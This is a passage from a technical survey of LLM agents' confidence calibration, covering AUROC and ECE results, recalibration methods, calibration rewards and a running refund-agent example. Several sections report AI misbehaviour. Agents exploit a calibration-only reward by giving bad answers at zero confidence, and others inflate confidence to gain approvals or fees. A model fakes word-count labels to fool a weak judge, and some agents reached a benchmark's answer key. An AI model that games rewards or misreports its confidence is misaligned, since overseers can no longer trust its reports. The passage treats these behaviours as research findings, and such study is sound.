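By contrast, every Claude Sonnet model in Barkan and colleagues' third experiment became more overconfident as it worked. The experiment had ten models attempt 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a related set of software repairs, and estimate their chance of success after every tool call. Each Sonnet model's AUROC first rose and then fell below its starting level, because its confidence rose quickly on tasks it would solve and slowly on tasks it would fail. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling successes from failures after finishing than after the first step. Models that reason before answering did no better than the others.

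The two studies may have found opposite drifts because of who gave the estimates. Barkan's agents rated their own work while doing it, whereas Kaddour's estimating agent read an unfinished record of work it wasn't doing itself, and could mistake a fix that hadn't been written yet for one that was going wrong. This is a guess, since the studies also used different models and tasks.

The largest study of mid-run confidence, *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested five open-weight models on research tasks. The models had 27 billion to one trillion parameters, and each was given a search engine and a tool for reading web pages. The 646 questions came from BrowseComp (whose answers take persistent browsing to find), its Chinese counterpart, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Each model attempted every question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt, and stated a confidence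 from 0 to 100 with each call.

Halfway through a run, no signal predicted the outcome with a mean AUROC above 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete. At the end, the mean AUROC for stated confidence rose to 0.85. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62. Classifiers that combined stated confidence with four token measures did no better than stated confidence alone.

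### Changes of search direction

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, where the agent drops one line of search and starts another. They illustrate it with a BrowseComp question about a man who was headmaster of a school between the 1940s and 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate, and became an ambassador in the 1970s. The answer is Francis L. Bartels.

| Step | What the agent did | Stated confidence |
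|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for headmasters who became ambassadors | 70% |
| 2 | Reworded the same search | 65% |
| 3 | Switched to headmasters with a Nobel-winning pupil | 60% |
| 4 | Switched again, combining the Nobel Prize with the ambassador | 55% |
| 5 | Opened the Wikipedia page on Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Searched for Nobel laureates from his school | 90% |
| 7 | Opened a page to confirm the answer | 95% |

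A developer who cancelled runs when confidence fell below 60% would have stopped this run at step 4, just before the agent found the right man. The 70% at the start was no more useful, because it applied to a search that the agent soon abandoned.

Another complication is that the study's main prompt asked how likely the current step was to bring in useful information, while the numbers in the table are tested against eventual success. An agent can give a low figure for one search and still succeed. But this mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers also tried two prompts with one of the models that asked for the chance of a correct final answer, and confidence was again weak early and strong at the end.

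Switches in approach were counted by searching the transcripts for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". This found 76% of the switches that human annotators had marked, with almost no false positives. On BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 before the last switch in a run and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

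One weakness of this comparison is that the steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, where confidence is more informative anyway. Li and colleagues found that the pattern holds for easy, medium and hard questions separately, which rules out difficulty as the full explanation but not closeness to the end.

On TerminalBench, where agents carry out coding tasks by typing commands, halfway AUROCs were higher, between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models. The proposed explanation is that commands change files, which makes an approach harder to abandon, and switches were rarer there than on BrowseComp. But the detector found switches in 50% of TerminalBench runs and only 37% of HLE runs, even though early confidence was a poor guide on HLE. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable because HLE runs are shorter, but switching is still very unlikely to be the only reason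 early confidence can be a poor guide.

In the middle of a run, an outside observer can predict success somewhat better than the agent's stated confidence does. In a small test on BrowseComp, a second model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's partial transcripts and looked for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, GLM-5.1's warnings had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's stated confidence. By the end, GLM-4.7's stated confidence was more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the warnings.

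### At the end of a research task

Final confidence was useful for ranking runs but not as a probability. In runs of 11 steps or more, the models were right 31% of the time, but their stated confidence averaged 77% halfway through and 65% at the end. Expected calibration error (ECE) at the end was 0.34, equal to the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The two can be equal only if the models were overconfident at essentially every confidence level they stated.

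The ranking is good enough to be useful in practice. Flagging answers with a stated confidence below 80% at the end of a run caught 46% of all wrong answers, and 95% of the flagged answers were wrong. When the same rule was applied halfway through, 68% of the flagged runs failed, hardly more than the 62% that failed overall. Li and colleagues therefore recommend waiting for the final stated confidence and restarting the task if it is low. For the same number of steps, this gave more correct answers than interrupting runs in progress.

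Part of the 0.85 must come from telling hard questions from easy ones, as expected from Zhou and colleagues' distinction between the two kinds of discrimination. But not all of it does, because for GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, confidence five steps after the last switch still had an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.82 within each band of difficulty.

Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.58 on finished patches, whereas final confidence on TerminalBench, which also involves coding, had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.87. The difference is therefore more likely to come from what the agent could observe than from coding itself. An agent on TerminalBench sees the output of its commands, and a research agent can check a candidate such as Bartels against each clue in the question. The reviewers could read the code but not run it, and a patch that reads well can still fail a test. If this is right,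 the refund agent's final confidence should be more informative when the file includes the order record and a photograph than when it has only the customer's message.

### Stated confidence against token measures

At the end of these research tasks, stated confidence clearly beat the token measures. The table averages Li and colleagues' results over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

| Signal | Mean AUROC at the end |
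|---|---|
| Stated confidence at the last step | 0.84 |
| Highest entropy of any token in the run | 0.70 |
| Perplexity of the last step | 0.67 |

Perplexity is the inverse of the length-normalised probability. The first figure differs slightly from 0.85 because it includes short runs. Stated confidence at the last step beat every token measure in 14 of the 15 combinations. The exception was Kimi K2.6 on BrowseComp, where token entropy over the last three steps reached 0.82 and stated confidence 0.79. For two of the models, the researchers also measured agreement among the eight attempts at each question. One of these measures, a version of semantic entropy, beat stated confidence on HLE, but it required eight attempts per question instead of one.

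In Kumaran's multiple-choice tests, calibrated token confidence was a better guide than self-reported confidence for models that answered without reasoning. No experiment has explained the reversal, so the reasons below are inferences from how the two kinds of study work.

The most important difference is probably that the token score covers a single letter in a multiple-choice test, but covers the text the model generates at each step in a research run. Much of that text is routine wording or search terms.

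Token probabilities also depend on the preceding text. Once the agent's reasoning has settled on Bartels, his name is a very likely continuation whether or not he is the right man. Asking for a confidence figure makes the model process the whole transcript again, this time to judge whether the answer is correct. A multiple-choice question answered from memory leaves no such transcript to assess, so asking adds less. Kumaran's results for reasoning models fit this account, since the models' stated confidence was often a better guide to correctness than their token probabilities.

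A fairer comparison would use the probability the model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether its finished answer is correct. If that probability predicted success as well as stated confidence does, the advantage of stated confidence would come from asking the question rather than from having the model write a number. Li and colleagues did not include this measure.

### Search tools and code tools

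The tools an agent uses may also affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a search engine with a code interpreter, using the small model Qwen2.5-3B. The model answered questions without tools, then with tools described only in its prompt, then after reinforcement learning to use them. The table shows its average stated confidence on questions it got wrong under all three conditions, so lower is better.

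| Questions and tool | No tool | Tool, prompt only | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA, search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024, code | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| AIME 2025, code | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| MATH-500, code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Searching raised agents' confidence in wrong answers, while running code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues attribute this difference to the feedback agents receive. A faulty program often crashes, which is a sign that something is wrong. A search engine returns pages for almost any query, and irrelevant pages that share words with the question can be mistaken for evidence. The refund agent's policy lookup resembles a search because it succeeds even if the policy doesn't cover the case.

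However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the tool, because the search questions were factual and the code questions mathematical. The model's confidence on mathematics also started at 0.97, so it had little room to rise. The code agent was still poorly calibrated. After training with the interpreter, its ECE on the two AIME competitions was about 0.69, worse than the search agent's 0.53 on Natural Questions. The claim that search inflates confidence therefore has better support than the claim that code keeps it accurate.

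As a remedy, Xuan and colleagues trained agents with a reward that depends on both the answer and the stated confidence $q$:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr) & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ -\beta_2\,q^2 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

This reward always gives a right answer at least 1 and a wrong answer at most 0. An earlier reward gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared error of $q$. Under that reward, right and wrong answers earn the same when the agent reports zero confidence. The agent can therefore avoid a penalty by giving a bad answer and reporting zero confidence in it. When the researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter search agent on the earlier reward, its accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 43% to 22%. Yet it would look like the best agent in the study on calibration measures alone, because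 its ECE dropped to 0.09 and its AUROC rose to 0.94.

With the new reward, accuracy was 46%, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.30, and AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.70. The code agent's ECE fell as well, to between 0.52 and 0.57 on AIME and from 0.15 to 0.06 on the easier MATH-500. Whether the reward favours honest numbers depends on its two weights. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest at

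$$q = \frac{\beta_1\,p}{\beta_1\,p + \beta_2\,(1-p)},$$

which equals $p$ only when $\beta_1 = \beta_2$. With $\beta_1$ twice as large as $\beta_2$, the best number to state for an even chance would be 67%.

### When models discuss an answer

Some systems have several agents discuss a question so they might catch each other's mistakes. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied groups of three to seven open-weight models on questions from medicine, finance, ethics and other fields. In each round, an agent saw the others' answers, reasoning and confidence, then kept or changed its answer and stated its confidence again.

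Confidence rose by 5.5 points in discussions that ended in a right answer and by 10.5 points in those that ended in a wrong one. Final confidence averaged 93 in the right discussions and 89 in the wrong ones. Subtracting the gains gives starting averages of about 88 and 79, so discussion cut the confidence gap from about nine points to four. Groups that ended up wrong started lower and had more room to rise, which may explain some of the narrowing but doesn't make final confidence more useful for deciding which answers to check.

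The length of the discussion predicted wrong answers better than that four-point difference did. When all agents agreed in the first round, the answer was right about 82% of the time, compared with 46% when they needed more rounds. Giving agents retrieved documents cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 75% to 36%, while increasing the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference.

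Confidence also rises when models argue against each other. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 policy debates among ten models, all now old. After each of three speeches, both sides privately stated their chance of winning. Winning differs from being right, but the two sides' true chances must add up to 100%, so a higher total shows overconfidence without a judge having to pick a winner. The average stated chance rose from 73% after the opening speeches to 83% after the last. In 62% of the debates, both sides ended at 75% or more.

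Each debater stated its final confidence that it would win after giving its own last speech but before seeing its opponent's. It had just added to its own case, but a calibrated debater would have allowed for the speech it hadn't seen. Even when the prompt told a model that it was debating an identical copy and had exactly a 50% chance of winning, its average confidence rose from 50% to 57%.

Agreement between separate models can mislead in the same way. Before starting work on Kaddour and colleagues' coding tasks, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, with 50% as the line between predicted success and failure. Only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When models all tend to overestimate success, their agreement shows little more than that tendency.

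### Figures for newer models

Princeton's reliability tracker has results for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all released in 2026. Their makers have since replaced these models, so the results serve only as a baseline for current agents. In an earlier version of the tests, some agents could reach the answer key for GAIA, one of the tracker's two benchmarks, through stray files or copies on the web. An agent that found the key would have good reason to be confident even if it couldn't do the task. The researchers blocked these routes before the latest runs.

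Among the 15 agents, calibration scores range from 0.36 to 0.93 (higher is better), but AUROCs range only from 0.54 to 0.75. Older models could do worse. On airline tasks, Claude 3.5 Haiku had a calibration score of 0.53 and an AUROC of 0.42, according to Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page, so it tended to be slightly more confident on the tasks it failed.

Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 shows accuracies of 63% and 80% on the two benchmarks, and "predictability" scores (one minus the Brier score) of 0.80 and 0.84. An agent that always stated its own success rate would score 0.77 and 0.84, so GPT-5.5's reports were better than this baseline on the first benchmark and almost no better on the second. GPT-5.5's averages match those of the sixth-ranked agent on the leaderboard, which has a calibration score of 0.89 and an AUROC of 0.74, both near the top.

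The tracker also measures something that limits how good an advance report could ever be. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and compute its outcome consistency from the share of successful runs $\hat p$:

$$C = (2\hat p - 1)^2.$$

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at the task and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. The 15 agents average between 0.55 and 0.87, so many of them solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. If an agent succeeded half the time at every task, an estimate based on the task alone couldn't distinguish its successful runs from its failed ones, even if the agent knew its own abilities perfectly, so a useful report would have to draw on what happened during the run.

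## Training and recalibrating the reports

A shop can get better confidence figures from its refund agent by correcting each number after the agent reports it, or a developer can train the model to state better numbers. Correction works with any model and needs only a file of audited decisions. Training requires access to the model's weights, but it can teach the model to give different numbers to cases that used to get the same one.

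### Platt scaling

Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999, fits a curve with two parameters to past decisions whose outcomes are known. The analyst converts each stated confidence $c$ to log odds, $s = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, and computes a corrected confidence

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}},$$

choosing the $a$ and $b$ that give the lowest log loss on the audited decisions. The slope $a$ stretches or squeezes the confidences, and $b$ moves them all up or down. With only two outcomes, temperature scaling is the special case in which $b$ is zero and $a$ is $1/T$.

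Suppose the refund agent wrote "90%" on 100 audited payments, of which 70 were right, and "60%" on another 100, of which 50 were right. The best fit is $a = 0.47$ and $b = -0.19$, which turns 90% into 70% and 60% into 50%. It would turn a new report of 80% into 61%. On the audited payments, the ECE falls from 0.15 to zero, the Brier score falls from 0.255 to 0.230, and the AUROC stays at 0.60.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the curve leaves it unchanged as long as the slope $a$ is positive. A negative slope reverses the order, which would help with an agent like Claude 3.5 Haiku on airline tasks by raising its AUROC from 0.42 to 0.58.

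A correction can therefore produce probabilities that are almost perfectly calibrated but barely distinguish successes from failures. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) recalibrated the token probabilities of a small DeepSeek coding agent on Python tasks. The ECE was 0.002, but the AUROC was only 0.52. The recalibrated probabilities had a Brier score of 0.230, slightly worse than the 0.229 from assigning every task the agent's overall success rate of 35.6%.

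### Using the whole trajectory

To improve discrimination without retraining the agent, the correction needs more information than the number it is correcting. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, take it from the token probabilities of the entire run. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), reduces each trajectory to 48 features of four kinds:

- how token confidence changes from one step to the next
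- how much it varies within a step
- its values at the first and last steps
- the shape of the run, such as the number of steps and their length

A logistic model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of success, just as Platt scaling does with one score. Because the model uses many features, it can give different predictions for two runs with the same final confidence. One version keeps every feature, and a reduced version sets most weights to zero. Zhang and colleagues chose a simple model because audited runs are expensive to collect. When trained on 100 to 400 runs, it had lower error and steadier results than neural networks.

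The table compares the reduced version with simpler measures on factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Each cell gives the ECE, then the AUROC.

| Source of confidence | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the agent | 0.121, 0.655 | 0.454, 0.593 | 0.656, 0.614 |
| Token probabilities, last step | 0.101, 0.699 | 0.424, 0.614 | 0.686, 0.604 |
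| The same, with temperature scaling | 0.071, 0.698 | 0.139, 0.610 | 0.436, 0.628 |
| HTC, reduced version | 0.068, 0.752 | 0.102, 0.706 | 0.031, 0.644 |

Temperature scaling cut calibration error by two thirds on GPQA and left the AUROC almost unchanged. It worked much less well on HLE, probably because a temperature can lower a confidence towards 50% but never below it, and agents get most HLE questions wrong. HTC improved discrimination noticeably on the first two sets. On HLE it mainly learned to output low confidences, since its ECE fell sharply while its AUROC was only slightly better than that of the agent's stated confidence.

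A model fitted to one kind of task doesn't always work on another. When Zhang and colleagues fitted HTC to SimpleQA and applied it to HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, it did slightly better than a model fitted to HotpotQA itself. When they fitted it to the exam questions of MMLU-Pro and applied it to HLE, the ECE was 0.504, compared with 0.031 for a model fitted to HLE. But the AUROC was nearly the same (0.645 and 0.644), so the model ranked answers about equally well and only its overall level of confidence was wrong. A shop that moves its agent from kettles to furniture might therefore be able to keep the fitted weights and collect only enough new audits to refit $a$ and $b$.

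They also fitted one general model to seven datasets and tested it on GAIA, the benchmark of research and web-browsing tasks. Its ECE was lower than that of a model fitted to GAIA (0.118 against 0.142), but its AUROC and Brier score were worse. All these versions need token probabilities for every step, which many hosted models don't return.

### Reading success from activations

Mammen and colleagues predict an agent's success from the model's activations, without asking the agent anything. Their action probe takes the final layer's activations at the end of each action, averages them over the run, compresses the average to 64 numbers and fits a logistic model. Platt scaling then turns the score into a probability. A second method measures how much the activations change between one part of a run and the next, for example from reasoning to action.

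The experiments covered three coding models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on command-line, database and Python tasks of up to ten turns. The AUROCs are for the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

| Method | Command line | Database | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated token probability | 0.627 | 0.624 | 0.555 |
| HTC | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.655 |
| Movement of activations | 0.761 | 0.771 | 0.646 |
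| Action probe | 0.814 | 0.842 | 0.711 |

In each of the nine combinations of model and task, the best AUROC and the best Brier score came from one of the two activation methods. The action probe was usually the better of the two, though it did worse than even HTC for the DeepSeek model on the command line.

Mammen and colleagues didn't compare their probes with the agents' stated confidence, so the results don't show how much a developer gains by reading activations instead of asking the agent. The agents always chose the most probable token and attempted each task once, so a probe could do well by recognising easy tasks, without detecting anything about how a particular run is going.

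### A reward for stating the true probability

Developers who change the model itself usually do so with reinforcement learning, and they need a reward that is highest when the stated number is honest. A common choice is $1-(c-Y)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is the Brier score of one decision, subtracted from one. If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected reward is

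$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2,$$

which is highest at $c = p$, where the expected Brier score is lowest.

The error must be squared because a reward based on the absolute error, $1-|c-Y|$, favors extreme reports. Its expected value is $pc + (1-p)(1-c)$, which is a straight line in $c$ and therefore highest at one end of the scale. With a 70% chance of success, an agent that states 70% earns 0.58 points on average, while one that states 100% earns 0.70. Training on this reward would teach the agent to state 100% whenever success was more likely than not.

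### Rewarding the answer and the number together

A model that earns points only for calibration could give answers it is sure are wrong and state 0%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* therefore adds a point for a right answer and calls the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

$$R = Y - (c-Y)^2.$$

If the model states its true chance of being right, $p$, its expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability.

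Some proper scoring rules cannot replace the squared error. With log loss, the expected reward for an honest report is $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the answer is right. This is zero when $p$ is 0 but negative when $p$ is between 0 and about 65%. On a hard question, the model would therefore get a higher expected reward by writing nonsense and stating 0% than by making an honest attempt. Log loss has this effect because its penalties have no limit.

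Even the squared version barely rewards improvement on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01 to $p^2$, compared with 0.10 under a plain right-or-wrong reward. That may be why the squared version halved the accuracy of Xuan and colleagues' small search agent.

RLCR maintained accuracy in the experiments. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, with some supporting paragraphs removed so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed, and tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets. The first three rows below use the same model, which was trained only to answer correctly.

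| Source of confidence | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37, 0.50 | 0.46, 0.50 |
| Separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07, 0.66 | 0.24, 0.58 |
| Token probability of the answer | 63.0% | 0.36, 0.72 | 0.42, 0.60 |
| Stated, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03, 0.69 | 0.21, 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, token probability ranked the answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence, and Platt scaling could probably have removed most of the token probability's calibration error. RLCR has a clearer advantage on unfamiliar questions, where its AUROC hardly dropped, while the classifier's fell by 0.08 and the token probability's by 0.12. RLCR's calibration carried over less well, with an average ECE of 0.21 on the new datasets.

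Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model with a reward of $2c - c^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, which is RLCR's reward multiplied out. They found much the same effect on factual questions. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

### Scoring every step against the final outcome

RLCR scores one stated confidence per answer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) extends the idea to long tasks. With every action, the agent states the probability $c$ that the whole attempt will succeed. After the attempt ends, the agent receives a reward of $1-(c-Y)^2$ for each stated probability, where $Y$ is the final outcome. Individual actions, such as an unproductive search, don't get their own labels, which suits tasks with many good routes to the goal.

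The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, working in three text environments: household chores (ALFWorld), adventure games (TextWorld) and a simulated online shop (WebShop). Hathidara first trained it on recordings of its own earlier runs. The table gives AUROCs for predicting a run's outcome from a single step.

| Signal | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
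| Stated confidence, after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Token entropy, before training | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |
| Token entropy, after training | 0.660 | 0.399 | 0.430 |
| Step depth and output length alone | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Stated confidence after training, with depth and length removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

Before training, token entropy was a far better guide than stated confidence. After training, stated confidence was better in all three environments, partly because entropy had become a worse guide. Training cut average entropy to about a sixth of its earlier level, and in two environments entropy became lower on steps from failing runs than on steps from successful ones. On ALFWorld, stated confidence after training was still a worse guide than entropy had been before training.

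A more serious qualification, shown in the fifth row of the table, is that a formula using only a step's position in the run and the amount of text the agent wrote does better than the trained confidence on ALFWorld and TextWorld. Successful and failed runs differ in length, so a step's position reveals a good deal about the outcome. When Hathidara removed the part of stated confidence that position and amount of text could explain, the remainder was close to chance before training but informative after it. The WebShop figures are the least certain because they rest on about 20 successful steps.

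Hathidara then trained the agent on live attempts at ALFWorld tasks, using four variants of the reward. ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the share of tasks solved stayed at about 20%. Much of that improvement came from learning the base rate, as Hathidara acknowledges. Only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and average stated confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The trained agents had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054, close to the score of about 0.05 they would have received by stating 5% on every step.

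The better evidence of learning comes from the first three steps of each attempt, where depth doesn't help predict success. The AUROC for those steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for a control that Hathidara rewarded only for writing its confidence in the right format. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% led to success, up from 49%.

The agent mostly learned which tasks it tends to fail. In one check before training, when it always chose its most probable token, it stated exactly 50% confidence at the first step of all 64 tasks. After training, its first stated confidence separated easy tasks from hard ones moderately well. But none of the four rewards reliably improved its ability to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task, and none met the criterion that Hathidara had fixed in advance. On TextWorld, this ability did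 improve in the first few steps, but Hathidara couldn't establish that the calibration reward was the cause.

This kind of training might teach the shop's agent to state low confidence whenever a damage claim has no photograph, but it probably wouldn't teach the agent to notice that it has misread the delivery date on a particular claim.

The form of the reward had little effect on the ranking. On WebShop recordings, six calibration rewards gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, too close to tell apart, while training on the task alone gave 0.56. One of the six was the absolute-error reward, which favours claims of certainty. Its result is consistent with the derivation because AUROC doesn't measure whether the numbers are too extreme.

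### Teaching by example

Developers can also train a model on the confidence it should have stated. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried this with Gemma 3 4B, whose stated confidence on trivia was barely better than chance. The researcher sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and set a target confidence based on how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The researcher then trained the model on its most common answer followed by that target, aiming to compress the information from ten samples into one stated number.

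The preregistered plan included a filter that kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model would not train on wrong answers. With this filter, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57% to 50%, and the plan's rules required stopping. The filter had removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low confidence targets. Almost all the remaining targets were 95%, so the model learned to write 95%.

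In a follow-up outside the registered plan, training on all 2,000 questions raised the AUROC to 0.774, above the 0.701 for the model's token entropy. A control with the same targets shuffled among the questions stayed at 0.501, so the gain did not come from practice with the format. But accuracy still fell to 50%, and the model now almost always gave one of two numbers. It wrote 95% on about half its answers, of which 77% were right, and 5% on the other half, of which 22% were right, for an ECE of about 0.18. Training had improved discrimination, and applying Platt scaling afterwards would remove most of the calibration error by relabelling the two groups.

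This method needs an answer key because its targets are based on the number of correct answers. The study describes these targets as self-consistency, but they don't measure whether the answers agree with each other.

### A marker for doubt

A number at the end of an answer arrives too late to change it. Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write the marker `<uncertain>` in the middle of its reasoning, at the point where it begins to doubt a fact. Software can then fetch documents before the model settles on an answer. The rewards were:

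| | Marker | No marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 3.5 | 5 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −2 |

If an agent has a chance $p$ of being right, these values give it an average score of $3.5p$ for using the marker and $5p - 2(1-p)$ for staying silent, so using the marker scores higher when $p$ is below 57%. A developer who wanted earlier warnings could raise the penalty for silent errors.

After training, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59% on six sets of factual questions. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, although part of that gain probably came from the model completing the required answer line more often, which it did 59% of the time before training and almost always afterwards. A system that added a probe on the activations around the marker, to decide when to fetch documents, caught 88% of wrong answers on one test set, compared with 15% before training. Of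 the answers it flagged, 83% were wrong, but the trained model was wrong on about 71% of the questions in the six sets, so flagging answers at random would also have caught mostly wrong ones.

### When a high number pays

All these rewards assume that the number affects the agent's reward only through its accuracy. That assumption fails if the shop approves any payment marked 90% or more and training also rewards the agent for completed refunds. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) describes this kind of double reward, in which the agent gains both from the report's accuracy and from what the report authorises. Only the reward for accuracy encourages the agent to report its true confidence.

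Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, work out when an agent does better by exaggerating. Let $t$ be the approval threshold, $p$ the true chance of success, $R$ the value of the task if approved, and $w_A$ and $w_C$ the weights on approval and calibration. For a payment with $p$ below $t$, stating $t$ beats stating $p$ whenever

$$w_A R > w_C\,(t-p)^2.$$

For the kettle payment, with a true chance of 55% and a threshold of 90%, exaggerating adds an expected penalty of $0.35^2$, or about 0.12. If approval is worth one point and calibration has the same weight, the agent gets the highest expected reward by stating 90%. This holds even for a payment that is certainly wrong, because the penalty is then only 0.81. RLCR avoids this problem because the point it gives for a right answer doesn't depend on the stated number.

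The shop can allow for exaggeration if it knows the weights. Suppose it wants to approve payments with a true chance of at least 80%, and approval is worth 0.01 relative to calibration. Exaggerating by more than ten points then lowers the agent's total reward. If the shop sets the threshold at 90%, the agent will mark payments between 80% and 90% as 90% and mark those below 80% honestly, so the shop will approve exactly the ones it wants. If approval is worth more than 0.04, no threshold can do this, because the agent gains by claiming 100% for some payments below 80%.

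Auditors are slow to detect exaggerated confidence. By Lovén and colleagues' formula, about 600 audited decisions at a given confidence are enough to detect that it is inflated by ten percentage points, with error rates of 5%. Detecting five points takes four times as many. The theory describes the best strategy under a given reward, but training may not produce that strategy.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that language models exaggerate their confidence when they gain from it. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) told a model its true chance of success on each task and had it report high or low confidence to a simulated user. The model earned a fee whenever the user delegated the task, whether or not it succeeded, but a failure could reduce the user's trust. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, and almost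 never reported low confidence on tasks it would probably complete.

The researchers then gave the model real mathematics questions and no information about its chances. When asked directly, it stated 82% confidence on average and got 73% right. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 points to 19. The difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 29 points to 14, so Platt scaling could not fully reverse the game's effect. Among answers given with at least 90% confidence, accuracy was 87% without the game and 74% with it.

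The model's incentive to exaggerate came only from the prompt, not from training. The experiment shows that a model can overstate its confidence when the prompt gives it a reason to, but it didn't test whether training on approvals would produce the habit. An agent whose instructions mention a threshold for automatic approval is in a similar position to the model in the game. Sato's draft standard creates the same incentive, since its sample guidance states the confidence an agent would need for approval.

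### Rewarding honesty separately

One remedy is to have a separate component report the confidence. Lovén and colleagues prove that if the agent chooses the action and a critic states the confidence, rewarded only for calibration, honest reporting is again the best strategy. The critic must have the same information as the agent, and small errors matter most for payments near the threshold, where they turn refusals into approvals. The small model that Xiao and colleagues trained on other models' records could serve as the critic. So could HTC or an activation probe, as long as nobody also trains the agent to score well on it.

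OpenAI has tried rewarding a single model separately for doing its task and for reporting on it honestly. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the model completes its task and then writes a "confession", in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and reports any uncertainties or judgement calls. A second reward depends only on the honesty of the confession. Admitting a failure doesn't reduce the reward for the task, so the model gains nothing by hiding one.

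Another model judges the confession and can also be fooled. Barak and colleagues argue that training should still favor honesty because it is easier. If a model cheats on a programming test, showing how it cheated is easier than inventing a convincing denial, and the judge can verify a specific admission more easily than it can search for every possible fault.

One test of the argument used a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write a letter with sentences of set lengths, and it learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words. The judge became worse at spotting such failures as training went on. The same judge also graded the confessions, yet their accuracy in these cases rose to nearly 100%. In later tests on other kinds of bad behaviour, training made the model much more likely to admit that it had failed an instruction, though not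 in every test.

Unlike a confidence report, a confession comes after the work is finished and gives verdicts and explanations, with no probability to check against outcomes. Barak and colleagues also found that confessions fail more often when the model is confused than when it has knowingly broken a rule. A refund agent that pays because it misread the policy doesn't know it has a mistake to confess. Rewarding honesty therefore removes a reason to overstate confidence but doesn't make the agent better at recognizing when it is wrong.

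## Acting on a reported confidence

Training and recalibration can make the refund agent's reported confidence more accurate, but the shop still has to decide whether to let a payment through when the agent marks it "90%". That decision should depend on what a mistake would cost and how often payments marked "90%" are right.

### The cost threshold

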